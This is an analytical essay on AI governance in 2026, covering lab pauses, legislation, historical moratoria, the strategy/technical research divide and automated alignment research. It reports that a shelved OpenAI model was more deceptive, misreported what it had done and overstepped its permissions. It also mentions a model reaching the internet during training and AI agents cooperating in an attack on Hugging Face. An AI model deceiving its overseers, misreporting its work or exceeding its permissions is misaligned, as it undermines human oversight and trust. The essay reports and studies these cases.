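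It was reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had harmed nobody outside the company and was not the one involved in the 20 September incident. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had found it hard to make a model more persistent without also making it more likely to overstep its permission.

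This is the best example from 2026 of a laboratory finding that led to restraint, but the tests were not the only pressure on OpenAI. It had paused training only eight days before and was under heavy public scrutiny, so the same results might have carried less weight a year earlier. The restraint was also brief. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models available by 19 November, less than eight weeks later. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then, and Google had new models too.

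### November: Anthropic delays without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. Amodei presented it as holding the company to a higher standard. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because AI was helping with the work. Evidence about the speed of progress may therefore have influenced Anthropic as much as evidence about alignment did.

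Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic risked an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had released several models in the months before the announcement.

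Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for 11 days, rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. They might have risen for other reasons, but a company that expects restraint to ruin it could find the rise somewhat reassuring.

The table compares the four decisions.

| Decision | Evidence that came first | How long it lasted | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | The attack on Hugging Face, and tests of Astra | Two weeks | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins of their own |
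| OpenAI stops training its most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet during training | 11 days | Anthropic kept releasing models during the autumn |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests | Under eight weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic and Google released new models |
| Anthropic delays pre-training (November) | No single incident; METR had found that progress was speeding up | At least six weeks | OpenAI's leaders called for standards to keep people in control |

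In each case the company decided for itself how long to hold back, and none of the rivals' responses in the last column amounted to a matching pause. Neither company said that alignment was infeasible. In his November essay, Amodei rejected stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change that belief.

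### Trump and the Super Intelligence Force

In September, after the July attack and the companies' disclosures had become public, Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that he still did not share these fears and maintained that nobody can put the brakes on AI development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he resists anything that might hinder the industry because he believes AI is critical to global competition and drives the stock market.

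His administration still did more after the incidents than his remarks suggest. He signed a voluntary accord with the companies at the end of September and set up a federal task force, which CBS News reported on 4 October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Within two weeks the task force had told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The companies then agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

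Trump's stated objection is about rivals, and an incident does little to answer it. If America's agents can break into a company, China's might too, and a president could see that as a reason to move faster. Evidence that nobody can control the most powerful systems would be a better answer, because two developers have little reason to race for something neither could use. Among the four audiences, such evidence would probably add most for a head of government who thinks mainly about winning. He would still have to believe it, and believe that his rival did too.

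### Congress and the voters

In Congress, the incidents were one of several causes of concern. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that by early December there were three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, which they see as a move from vague statements to concrete text. None had become law, and most of the strongest bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

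It is unclear how much of this movement came from evidence about AI systems. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. AP also traces some of the urgency to a scandal involving the head of Nvidia, which raised fears that advanced chips had reached China. The scandal is not evidence about whether anyone can align a model. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits, told AP that she had become more optimistic about federal rules because the public was more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

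Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's review of Anthropic's draft bill, noted in November that the incidents disclosed so far had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Under the draft, a court could block a model only if the model could foreseeably, and soon, kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A judge could apply this rule to one model without deciding whether alignment in general was possible.

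Senator Bernie Sanders came closer to arguing that control is infeasible. He told the Senate it was insane to keep building a technology that, according to many of the most knowledgeable people in the world, "we cannot control". The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar has two parts that need different evidence. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes the first as a halt on training very large systems until a federal process for reviewing their safety is working. To justify the halt, Sanders needs to show only that no such process exists. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, which is much easier to justify if control is impossible in principle. His evidence for that impossibility was expert opinion, but many experts who say that people cannot control such systems may mean only that nobody knows how yet.

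Polls show more clearly that voters are uneasy about AI than why. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports a November exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Someone who objects to a data center's noise and its effect on her electricity bill would give the same answer to that question as someone who fears an AI takeover. Voters also passed measures to restrict data centers in many places (more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's count, about 33 by Landes's), and Landes attributes these votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

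Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but that it is unclear what lawmakers will do with it. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. The caucus would at least give legislators a regular way to hear about evidence.

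An experiment could separate these influences better than a poll. Researchers might brief one group of legislators on a real incident, brief a second on why alignment may be infeasible, and give a third no briefing, then ask all three whether they would support a two-year halt. If about half would support it without a briefing, researchers would need almost 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. The three groups would total nearly 1,200 people, more than twice the membership of Congress, so researchers would have to recruit state legislators. They would also have to ask about halts of different lengths, because a briefing might persuade legislators to support a six-week halt but not a 30-year one.

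At least one movement for a costly halt to AI has formed without the evidence Wei Dai thought it would need. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to stop all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and with a budget of over a million dollars. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. This argument applies even if alignment is feasible, as long as lawmaking is slower than the technology. It is too early to tell whether the campaign will persuade many people.

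### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They wanted the work to wait until scientists had better assessed the dangers or found ways to stop altered organisms from spreading.

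The pause was based on theory and expert warnings. There had been no real incident, such as someone falling ill, and no laboratory demonstration of harm. Scientists around the world seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

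In the 1974 letter, scientists cited an unsolved problem and asked for time to work on it, much as people who want developers to prove their systems safe do now. They did not rely on proof that safety was infeasible. The moratorium also required very little sacrifice. It covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field, lasted about seven months for most of them, and began before companies had products to sell. The scientists who asked for restraint were largely the ones who would have done the work. AI developers in 2026 had far more money at stake and closer rivals, yet OpenAI still stopped some work on its own. The 1974 case gives little reason to think AI developers would stop work for years.

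### The test moratorium of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

With nuclear testing, visible harm came first. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. Over the next few years, scientists found radioactive strontium from bomb tests in milk and in children's teeth. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling took a petition for a test ban, signed by thousands of scientists, to the United Nations.

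The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. France had not joined them and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to war, they and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign.

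An argument resembling infeasibility played some part here. In 1956, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that even small doses of radiation cause some genetic damage. If so, no test that spreads fallout is harmless, however careful the testers are. But the conclusion was disputed, particularly for cancer, and officials could reply that the risk to any one person was tiny. The argument concerned only one way of testing bombs, and people took it seriously partly because they already knew about the fishing boat.

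In 1957 Edward Teller and two other weapons scientists told President Eisenhower that, with more testing, they could develop nuclear bombs that produced almost no fallout. A test ban would have stopped that research, just as critics of an AI pause say it would hold up alignment research. The argument worried Eisenhower, but he agreed to a testing moratorium the following year without first requiring proof that a clean bomb was impossible.

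Technical evidence had more effect on what the treaty covered. The governments could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, but could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. They left underground testing legal as a result, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout while restricting the arms programmes relatively little. A comparable AI agreement might let developers keep training powerful models in secure facilities but forbid releasing them, which would fall well short of the halt MIRI wants.

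The test ban treaty came more than nine years after fallout hit the fishing boat. MIRI's researchers had expected the world to have about that long before AGI. If an AI agreement took as long after the July attack, it would arrive in late 2035.

### How a halt starts and how it ends

None of the 1974 letter, the 1963 treaty or the pauses of 2026 depended on proof that safety was infeasible. Visible harm was enough in some cases and an unsolved problem in others. Wei Dai's assumption is therefore false as a claim about what has to happen before anybody accepts restraint. But he was writing about "very costly" social solutions, and most of these examples were brief or left the people involved a good alternative. Nobody has tested whether visible harm would persuade governments to give up the benefits of AGI for 30 years. Evidence of infeasibility is also untested, because researchers have not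 yet produced any strong enough to convince the field.

The cases also suggest that people need different evidence to end a halt than to begin one. OpenAI resumed training in October after finding and repairing flaws in its research environments, and biologists resumed most of their work after Asilomar settled on containment methods. Both halts began because of harm or fear and ended when people believed they had a solution. If OpenAI's engineers had found that every repaired environment leaked again, or that better training made its models more deceptive, they would have had a much stronger reason to continue the pause. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it would be unlikely to keep that promise for ten years unless it thought no solution was coming.

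Atmospheric testing fits this pattern reasonably well, because no one found a way to explode a large bomb in the open air without fallout, and the ban is still in force. The other explanation is that the nuclear powers could test underground and no longer needed to test in the atmosphere. Germany's exit from nuclear energy doesn't fit, since many other countries kept running reactors. Political opposition can sustain a halt even where engineers think they know how to work safely.

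Campaigners who want a short halt can therefore use existing evidence, and have little reason to wait for a research programme to fail. A long halt is harder to argue for after the first repairs. After the September incident, OpenAI took 11 days to make repairs that it considered adequate. To argue that training should have stayed stopped, a critic would have needed evidence that these repairs did not address the underlying problem. METR and Redwood were the outsiders best placed to provide that evidence, but they had not yet been able to verify even the earlier repairs.

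## How the line between strategy and technical research is drawn

METR and Redwood used technical research skills to review OpenAI's safeguards and help outsiders judge whether they could rely on the company. This kind of work has no obvious place when people divide the field into "technical research" and "strategy". They have usually defined technical research first and put most of what was left under strategy, including the problem of getting companies and states to act together. As a result, the topics grouped under strategy mainly have in common that they aren't technical research.

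### How strategy became everything else

In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), began a series of posts on strategy with *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He listed strategic questions instead of defining strategy. They included how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how hard it would be to create "Friendly AI" (a common name at the time for AI with goals that are good for people), how to recruit talented researchers, and whether those researchers could work on a seastead, a settlement at sea outside any country's territory. A question counted as strategic if the answer would help people decide what to do.

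That November, in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, he gave a clearer scheme. "Meta-work" gathers money, skills and people. "Strategy work" improves people's understanding of the problem so that they can choose what to do. "Direct work" attacks the problem, "whether this involves technical research, political action" or something else. On this scheme, an engineer who designs a safer system and a lobbyist who campaigns for a treaty both do direct work, while someone who compares their chances of success does strategy.

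However, Muehlhauser added that he knew of no group pushing to regulate or ban AGI development. Hardly anyone was working directly on coordination, so it came up mostly as an option for strategists to consider, which may partly explain why it remained a topic for them.

Muehlhauser also drew the line differently. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of an online book, he describes several "technical research problems", such as how to preserve an AI system's goals when its picture of the world changes, and "strategic research problems", such as how to reduce the risk of an arms race. Under his November scheme, preventing an arms race would be direct work, like alignment, but here he classes it as strategic rather than technical.

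MIRI (2013) separated strategic research from research on Friendly AI, and still defined strategy by its purpose, which was to show "how technologies will evolve and which interventions available today are most promising". But MIRI had no heading for research on how to make an agreement between developers hold, so researchers would probably have had to call such work strategy.

The use of "strategy" to mean whatever is left over after technical research is clearest in advice to donors and job-seekers. In 2016, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, named "important technical problems" and the analysis of "strategic and policy considerations" as two kinds of useful work. A year later, the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, directed readers to a separate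 guide on technical research before introducing "another topic that is just as important", which included how to avoid an arms race. 80,000 Hours' 2021 *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* also began with technical research, then said that "there are many other important questions to address" and grouped them under AI strategy.

The order in which someone lists topics is weak evidence of how important they think each one is. 80,000 Hours considered policy and strategy just as important as technical research, and relatively more neglected. But a job-seeker who reads "many other important questions" learns only that the questions are not technical, and has no reason to think that they belong together or that the same people could answer them.

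In a 2017 post, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defined AI strategy research as work on "how humanity can best navigate the transition" to advanced AI. He included the transition's political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. Alignment seems to be a large part of navigating the transition well, but his list doesn't mention it. He later marked the post as no longer endorsed.

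Flynn had adapted the definition from Muehlhauser and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He also quoted a draft in which Dafoe divided "AI strategy" into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. By the time the finished agenda appeared, the field had a different name. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, wrote that "AI governance" studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", and divided it into three clusters. He explained them by comparing the task to building a city:

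- The *technical landscape* corresponds to facts such as the price and strength of steel.
- *AI politics* corresponds to what developers, residents and businesses want, and how they might get in each other's way.
- *AI ideal governance* corresponds to the best plan for the city's infrastructure, laws and norms.

He had dropped the draft's separate cluster for writing the policies that would get the city built. Otherwise, the new field of governance covered much the same topics as the old field of strategy.

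Dafoe also defined AI governance by its own subject rather than as whatever technical research leaves out. AI safety, he wrote, "focuses on the technical questions of how AI is built", while AI governance focuses on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. He thought good institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. Krueger made a similar argument about coordination in the 2018 dispute.

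Some later writers returned to Muehlhauser's older meaning. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, defined strategy as "doing research to inform interventions to achieve a particular goal". By this definition, a strategist might recommend either an alignment method or a treaty. He also thinks technical safety research informs strategy, because understanding how an AI system could cause a disaster helps to show what would prevent it.

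Another writer divided AI safety into four "work groups" (technical safety, governance, strategy and movement building) and compared strategy to the executive branch, with the other groups as its departments. A reader asked whether people in governance should therefore defer to strategists. The writer thought "defer" was a bit strong, but suspected that people in governance would want strategists' help with questions such as how much support each competing plan has.

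A draft textbook chapter, *AI safety strategies landscape*, uses "strategy" most broadly, calling alignment "only one class of strategy". The job title "AI strategist" could now refer to someone who designs treaties, someone who decides whether treaties are worth designing, or, at a stretch, an alignment researcher.

### Four ways to draw the line

People can draw the line by *method*, classing work that uses mathematics, code and experiments as technical research and work that uses social science, law and history as strategy. CISAC, a centre for security research at Stanford University, took this approach in its announcement of a talk by Dafoe, *Governing the AI Revolution*, which stated that governance work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". But sorting by method can put work in a different category from the problem it addresses. In 2013, MIRI's examples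 of mathematical research on Friendly AI included a paper by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues about how computer programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a coordination problem, and MIRI presumably classed the paper as alignment because it was mathematics.

Under Dafoe's definition, the line depends on whether the problem lies in the AI system or its setting. A flaw in how a model learns its goals would be a technical problem, whatever methods researchers used to study it, while a flaw in the law on releasing models would be a governance problem.

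Another way to draw the line is by who has to act on the result. On this test, a finding is technical if a single developer can use it without anyone else's agreement, and strategic if governments or several companies have to act together. Stein-Perlman organises much of his account of strategy around what each kind of actor can do. His list for AI companies includes alignment research, but also coordinating or merging with rivals and becoming transparent to an outside auditor. A company can therefore work on both alignment and coordination, and a method it develops may matter only if others adopt it.

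Finally, Muehlhauser's November 2012 scheme draws the line by *level*. Strategy is choosing what to aim for, and direct work is pursuing an aim already chosen.

The table applies all four criteria to five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Method | Object | Who acts on the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Technical | System | Developers and governments | Direct work, and sometimes strategy |
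| Verifying limits on computing power | Mostly technical | Setting | Governments | Direct work |
| Cooperation among AI agents | Technical | Both | Mostly developers | Direct work |
| Safety cases | Mixed | Both | Developers and regulators | Direct work |
| Treaty design | Law and social science | Setting | Governments | Direct work |

Some work is hard to classify as either strategy or technical research. Testing one model's hacking ability helps its developer decide whether to release it, which is direct work. But a donor can use a series of such tests over several years to see how fast the danger is growing and decide what to fund. Verifying a limit on computing power takes engineers, although they inspect a country's data centres rather than an AI system's behaviour. Research on cooperation among AI agents is technical, but it also concerns the setting in which each agent acts, because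 that setting includes the other agents. A safety case combines test results with an argument about how people will use the system, and a regulator may have to accept it before the developer can go ahead.

Treaty design is the only one of the five that falls outside technical research by method, object and audience, so it is the one people are most likely to call strategy. By level, however, it is direct work, as training a model is. The person drafting an inspection clause is not choosing humanity's priorities, because somebody has already decided that a treaty is worth having.

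The best criterion for drawing the line depends on the decision. An employer hiring someone to code a test should look at the method. A donor who wants to know whether anyone is working on a particular danger should look at the object of study, since ten mathematicians could all be studying the same property of a single system. A researcher deciding where to send her results needs to know who can act on them. Level matters most when people disagree about whether one kind of work has to wait for another.

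### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "technical AI governance" to "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can show where governments need to intervene, help them judge whether a proposed rule would work, and create new options, for example by making a previously unenforceable rule enforceable.

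An example with invented numbers shows how closely the engineering and the diplomacy depend on each other. Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10^25 calculations, and a chip in practice performs 4 × 10^14 calculations per second. A state that secretly used 1,000 chips would need

10^25 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the limit. Now suppose the state has declared 100,000 chips to inspectors and is cheating with 1,000 of them. Each chip keeps a record of its work that its owner cannot alter. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every cheating chip is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent. One visit every nine months would therefore usually catch the state before it finished.

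If negotiators lower the limit to 10^24 calculations, the same 1,000 chips need only 29 days, and inspectors have to visit about ten times as often. A government that would never accept monthly visits might then prefer the higher limit. Engineers need to know the proposed limit before they can design the checks, and negotiators need to know what the checks can detect before they can agree on a limit. The scheme fails if the chips' records are easy to forge. Dafoe similarly asked in 2018 how far outsiders would be able to observe whether an AI system was safe, since agreements that don't rely on intrusive inspections would depend on it.

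Technical AI governance has grown as a field since then. The International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a workshop on it in 2025, MIRI set up a technical governance team, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want more technical tools for governance.

Better tools do not make anyone want an agreement, and even if a detector caught every violation, someone would still have to punish the violators. The name "technical AI governance" also partly reflects the old habit of assuming that governance is non-technical, since otherwise nobody would need to add "technical".

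### Whether research on AI agents helps people cooperate

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), sorts problems by the number of people and AI systems involved, rather than by whether they are strategic or technical. One person may rely on one system, such as a personal assistant, or on many. Several people may share one system, such as one that manages a city's traffic, or rely on many systems that also deal with each other, as companies in an automated economy would. Alignment research has mostly been about one person and one system. The other combinations raise coordination questions that researchers can study with mathematics and code.

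Critch followed the agenda with an overview of existing research areas, assessing how much contributing to each or learning from it might reduce existential risk. He did not expect much from work on learning a single user's preferences, partly because companies had commercial reasons to do it anyway. He rated research on accountability and on combining many people's preferences higher because it could help governments. Officials find it hard to insist on accountable AI if companies can reply that nobody knows how to build it, so researchers may first need to show that it is possible. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs is useful to a regulator for the same reason.

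Technical research might also help by giving AI agents ways to cooperate that people lack. Suppose developers A and B each hand the decision in the payoff table to a program, and each program can read the other's code. A's program holds back if B's code is identical to its own, and otherwise races. If B uses the same program, both hold back and get 3. If B switches to a program that races, A's program races too, and B gets only 1. Neither developer gains by switching, although the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call this a "program equilibrium". The rule is fragile because the programs stop cooperating if their code differs by even one harmless character. LaVictoire and colleagues showed how programs with different code can cooperate by proving facts about each other's behaviour.

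In 2021 Critch described a future in which companies automate their management and trade with one another so quickly that people lose control of the economy, without any one system seizing power. Christiano replied that good alignment between each system and the people it served would basically prevent this. He agreed that AI research aimed at making cooperation easier can be worthwhile, but he thought reasonably well aligned systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do. He therefore thought that work to improve coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than research on how multiple agents learn or on the mathematics of collective choice.

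The aligned advisers who would tell A and B to race illustrate his point that the two kinds of problem are similar, but they make it harder to believe that alignment alone would prevent Critch's scenario. The program equilibrium, however, points to a real difference, because people cannot read each other's minds. It would help A and B only if each could understand the other's program and be sure that this program would make the decision. Today's AI agents are neural networks that nobody can fully interpret, and neither company would be happy to give its rival a copy.

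For the next few years, inspections would probably help an agreement between rival companies more than research on cooperative agents would. That research is more immediately relevant to agents that already work together, but better cooperation among agents is not always good for people. For example, OpenAI's agents were cooperating when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether technical safety work is safe in itself

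In 2024, Critch argued that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. For example, an AI system that obeys its user can help that user build an unsafe AGI. When researchers find a better way to make a system do what people want, companies also tend to adopt it almost immediately and release products sooner as a result. Critch sympathised with researchers who want a topic that is certain to help so they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but he thought no such topic existed and that researchers have to work out how people are likely to use their results.

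He also warned that large alliances often form by persuading people to treat different ideas as the same. People who want different things can all support "safety" or "alignment" without noticing that they disagree. One reader was especially frustrated to hear newcomers use the two words interchangeably.

Another reader replied that Critch's conclusion depends on how one defines alignment. If an obedient system helps its user destroy the world, this reader would say that its developers had aligned it and things went wrong anyway. That matches the usual definition of technical alignment, which is based on what developers and users intend. The reader added that research on obedience still helps on average if misaligned systems are a much larger danger than systems that obey the wrong people.

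An example with invented numbers shows what this reply assumes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover by a misaligned system and a 5 percent chance of catastrophic misuse, and that at most one of them can happen. Suppose also that an advance in obedience halves the chance of takeover but makes misuse one and a half times as likely. The total risk then falls from 25 percent to 17.5 percent. If we swap the two starting chances, the same advance raises the total from 25 percent to 32.5 percent. Anyone who calls the advance helpful is therefore relying on an estimate of how people will use it, which is a simple version of the social model that Critch wants researchers to have.

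Someone else objected that every general claim is an approximation. No ball bearing is a perfect sphere, but engineers can usually treat it as one. "Technical safety research is helpful" may likewise be accurate enough for most researchers to rely on. The approximation is poor when a method makes a dangerous system easier to sell, as in Krueger's "ditch of danger". It is probably better for demonstrations of danger and tests of dangerous capabilities, which one of Critch's readers singled out as overwhelmingly positive. Even so, a developer could misuse a reassuring test result.

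Critch agreed with a reader that research on aligning AI with human flourishing, not just with a user's wishes, could be more helpful. But he maintained that in practice nobody could check whether even that research would help without considering how individuals, businesses and governments would use it.

### What the division costs and what it gains

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's boundaries affect what researchers read, who works with whom and whom the public treats as an expert. The gap Wei Dai noticed in 2019 between governance researchers' assumptions and technical researchers' doubts may be one such effect.

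A residual category also has no shared method, so it is hard to train or hire people for it. In 2013, MIRI spent a minority of its research budget on strategic research, partly because good strategic research was "difficult to purchase". Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis lacked a clear write-up. Academics also tended to ignore strategic papers, which crossed disciplines and relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share.

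Mathematics was much easier to promote. Within hours of posting a draft of one result, MIRI received comments from several professional mathematicians, including the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers. A mathematician could enjoy the problem without agreeing with MIRI about AI. *So you want to save the world*, an early post on LessWrong, had also told readers that mathematicians and computer scientists would have to help. MIRI's reasoning made sense for a small organisation that was already good at mathematics. But if everyone reasons this way, problems that are easy to state attract more and more people, while the others remain hard to work on.

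Treating coordination as part of strategy can also delay it. In 2017, Flynn thought that putting policies into practice was "mostly stalled" until researchers had disentangled the large strategic questions, which very few people seemed able to do. He advised most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, to build their skills, seek positions of influence and be ready to act later. He had good reasons to be cautious, since laws are hard to reverse and arms races are much easier to start than to stop. A reader replied that delay can do as much harm as a poor policy, because other people, most of whom care less about rigour and welfare, will push for their own policies in the meantime.

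Jade Leung, a governance researcher who commented on Flynn's draft, noticed that his scheme went straight from strategy to implementation and left out policy research, which compares possible rules and agreements before anyone campaigns for one. Economists, lawyers and historians of arms control already had methods for this. Flynn's list of the experts he most needed included people who knew international law, institutional design and Chinese politics. He wanted them mainly to advance strategy, but some could have started on specific agreements without waiting for the strategy work.

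Specialisation has benefits, though. Dafoe advised researchers to choose questions that suit their abilities and interests, and warned that even a field as new as AI governance takes several months to learn. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer each have a year for research, and each would need four months to learn the other's field. If both do so, they have 16 months left between them instead of 24. If each spends a month talking to the other instead, they have 22. That month is easily worthwhile if it stops the engineer from designing checks for a treaty no government would sign.

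Some people at MIRI hoped that technical work would also improve strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant explains that they moved from strategy to technical research partly because they expected certain strategic insights to come only from work on Friendly AI. A reader of Muehlhauser's November 2012 post had questioned this, since there were many possible paths to AGI and mathematical research on one might reveal little about the dangers of the others. The doubt seems fair in hindsight, because today's most capable systems are large neural networks, which were not the main subject of MIRI's mathematics in 2013.

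One of Flynn's readers wondered why the field was trying to train its own strategists when it could ask outside experts. The reader suggested forming several independent teams, each with people such as a machine-learning expert, a game theorist, a policy specialist, a historian and an investor in AI companies. The reader thought that if the teams all recommended the same action, that would be good evidence for taking it.

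## How hard each problem looks now and where added effort counts

However people draw the line between strategy and technical research, someone with a year or a million dollars to spend has to decide where it would do the most good. Effective altruists, who try to compare causes on this basis, usually consider three factors: how large a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress more effort would bring) and how neglected it is (how little effort it gets already). The factors multiply together:

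good per extra person = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person).

Failing at either alignment or coordination could end in catastrophe, so the size of each problem does little to show which should come first. The comparison depends mostly on the other two factors.

Timelines matter because a project can help only if it finishes before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a treaty project takes six years and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, while a better test for deception takes one year and would cut it by 1 point. If dangerous systems will arrive in either three years or ten, the treaty is the better choice only if the chance of three years is below 75 percent. Short timelines favour fast projects on either problem, so they would also favour a quick audit law over a slow programme of alignment theory. *We’re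 Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and formerly Open Philanthropy, deals with this uncertainty. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, and the others plan for a range of longer timelines.

### Automated alignment research

Much of the good news about alignment in 2026 came from AI systems that do some of the research themselves. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with very little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that help build their successors could also help alignment research keep up.

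A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and hallucination. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

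The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A method that raised a model from 40 percent to 70 percent, for example, closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests for each failure, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

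For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, the agents could win without having better ideas on average. If each idea had a 2 percent chance of being excellent, 150 attempts would produce at least one excellent idea 95 percent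 of the time, while four attempts, about the number of human ideas per failure, would do so only 8 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and emphasise how cheaply agents can search. Running a model as a researcher cost them about $4 an hour, and they paid people $150 an hour.

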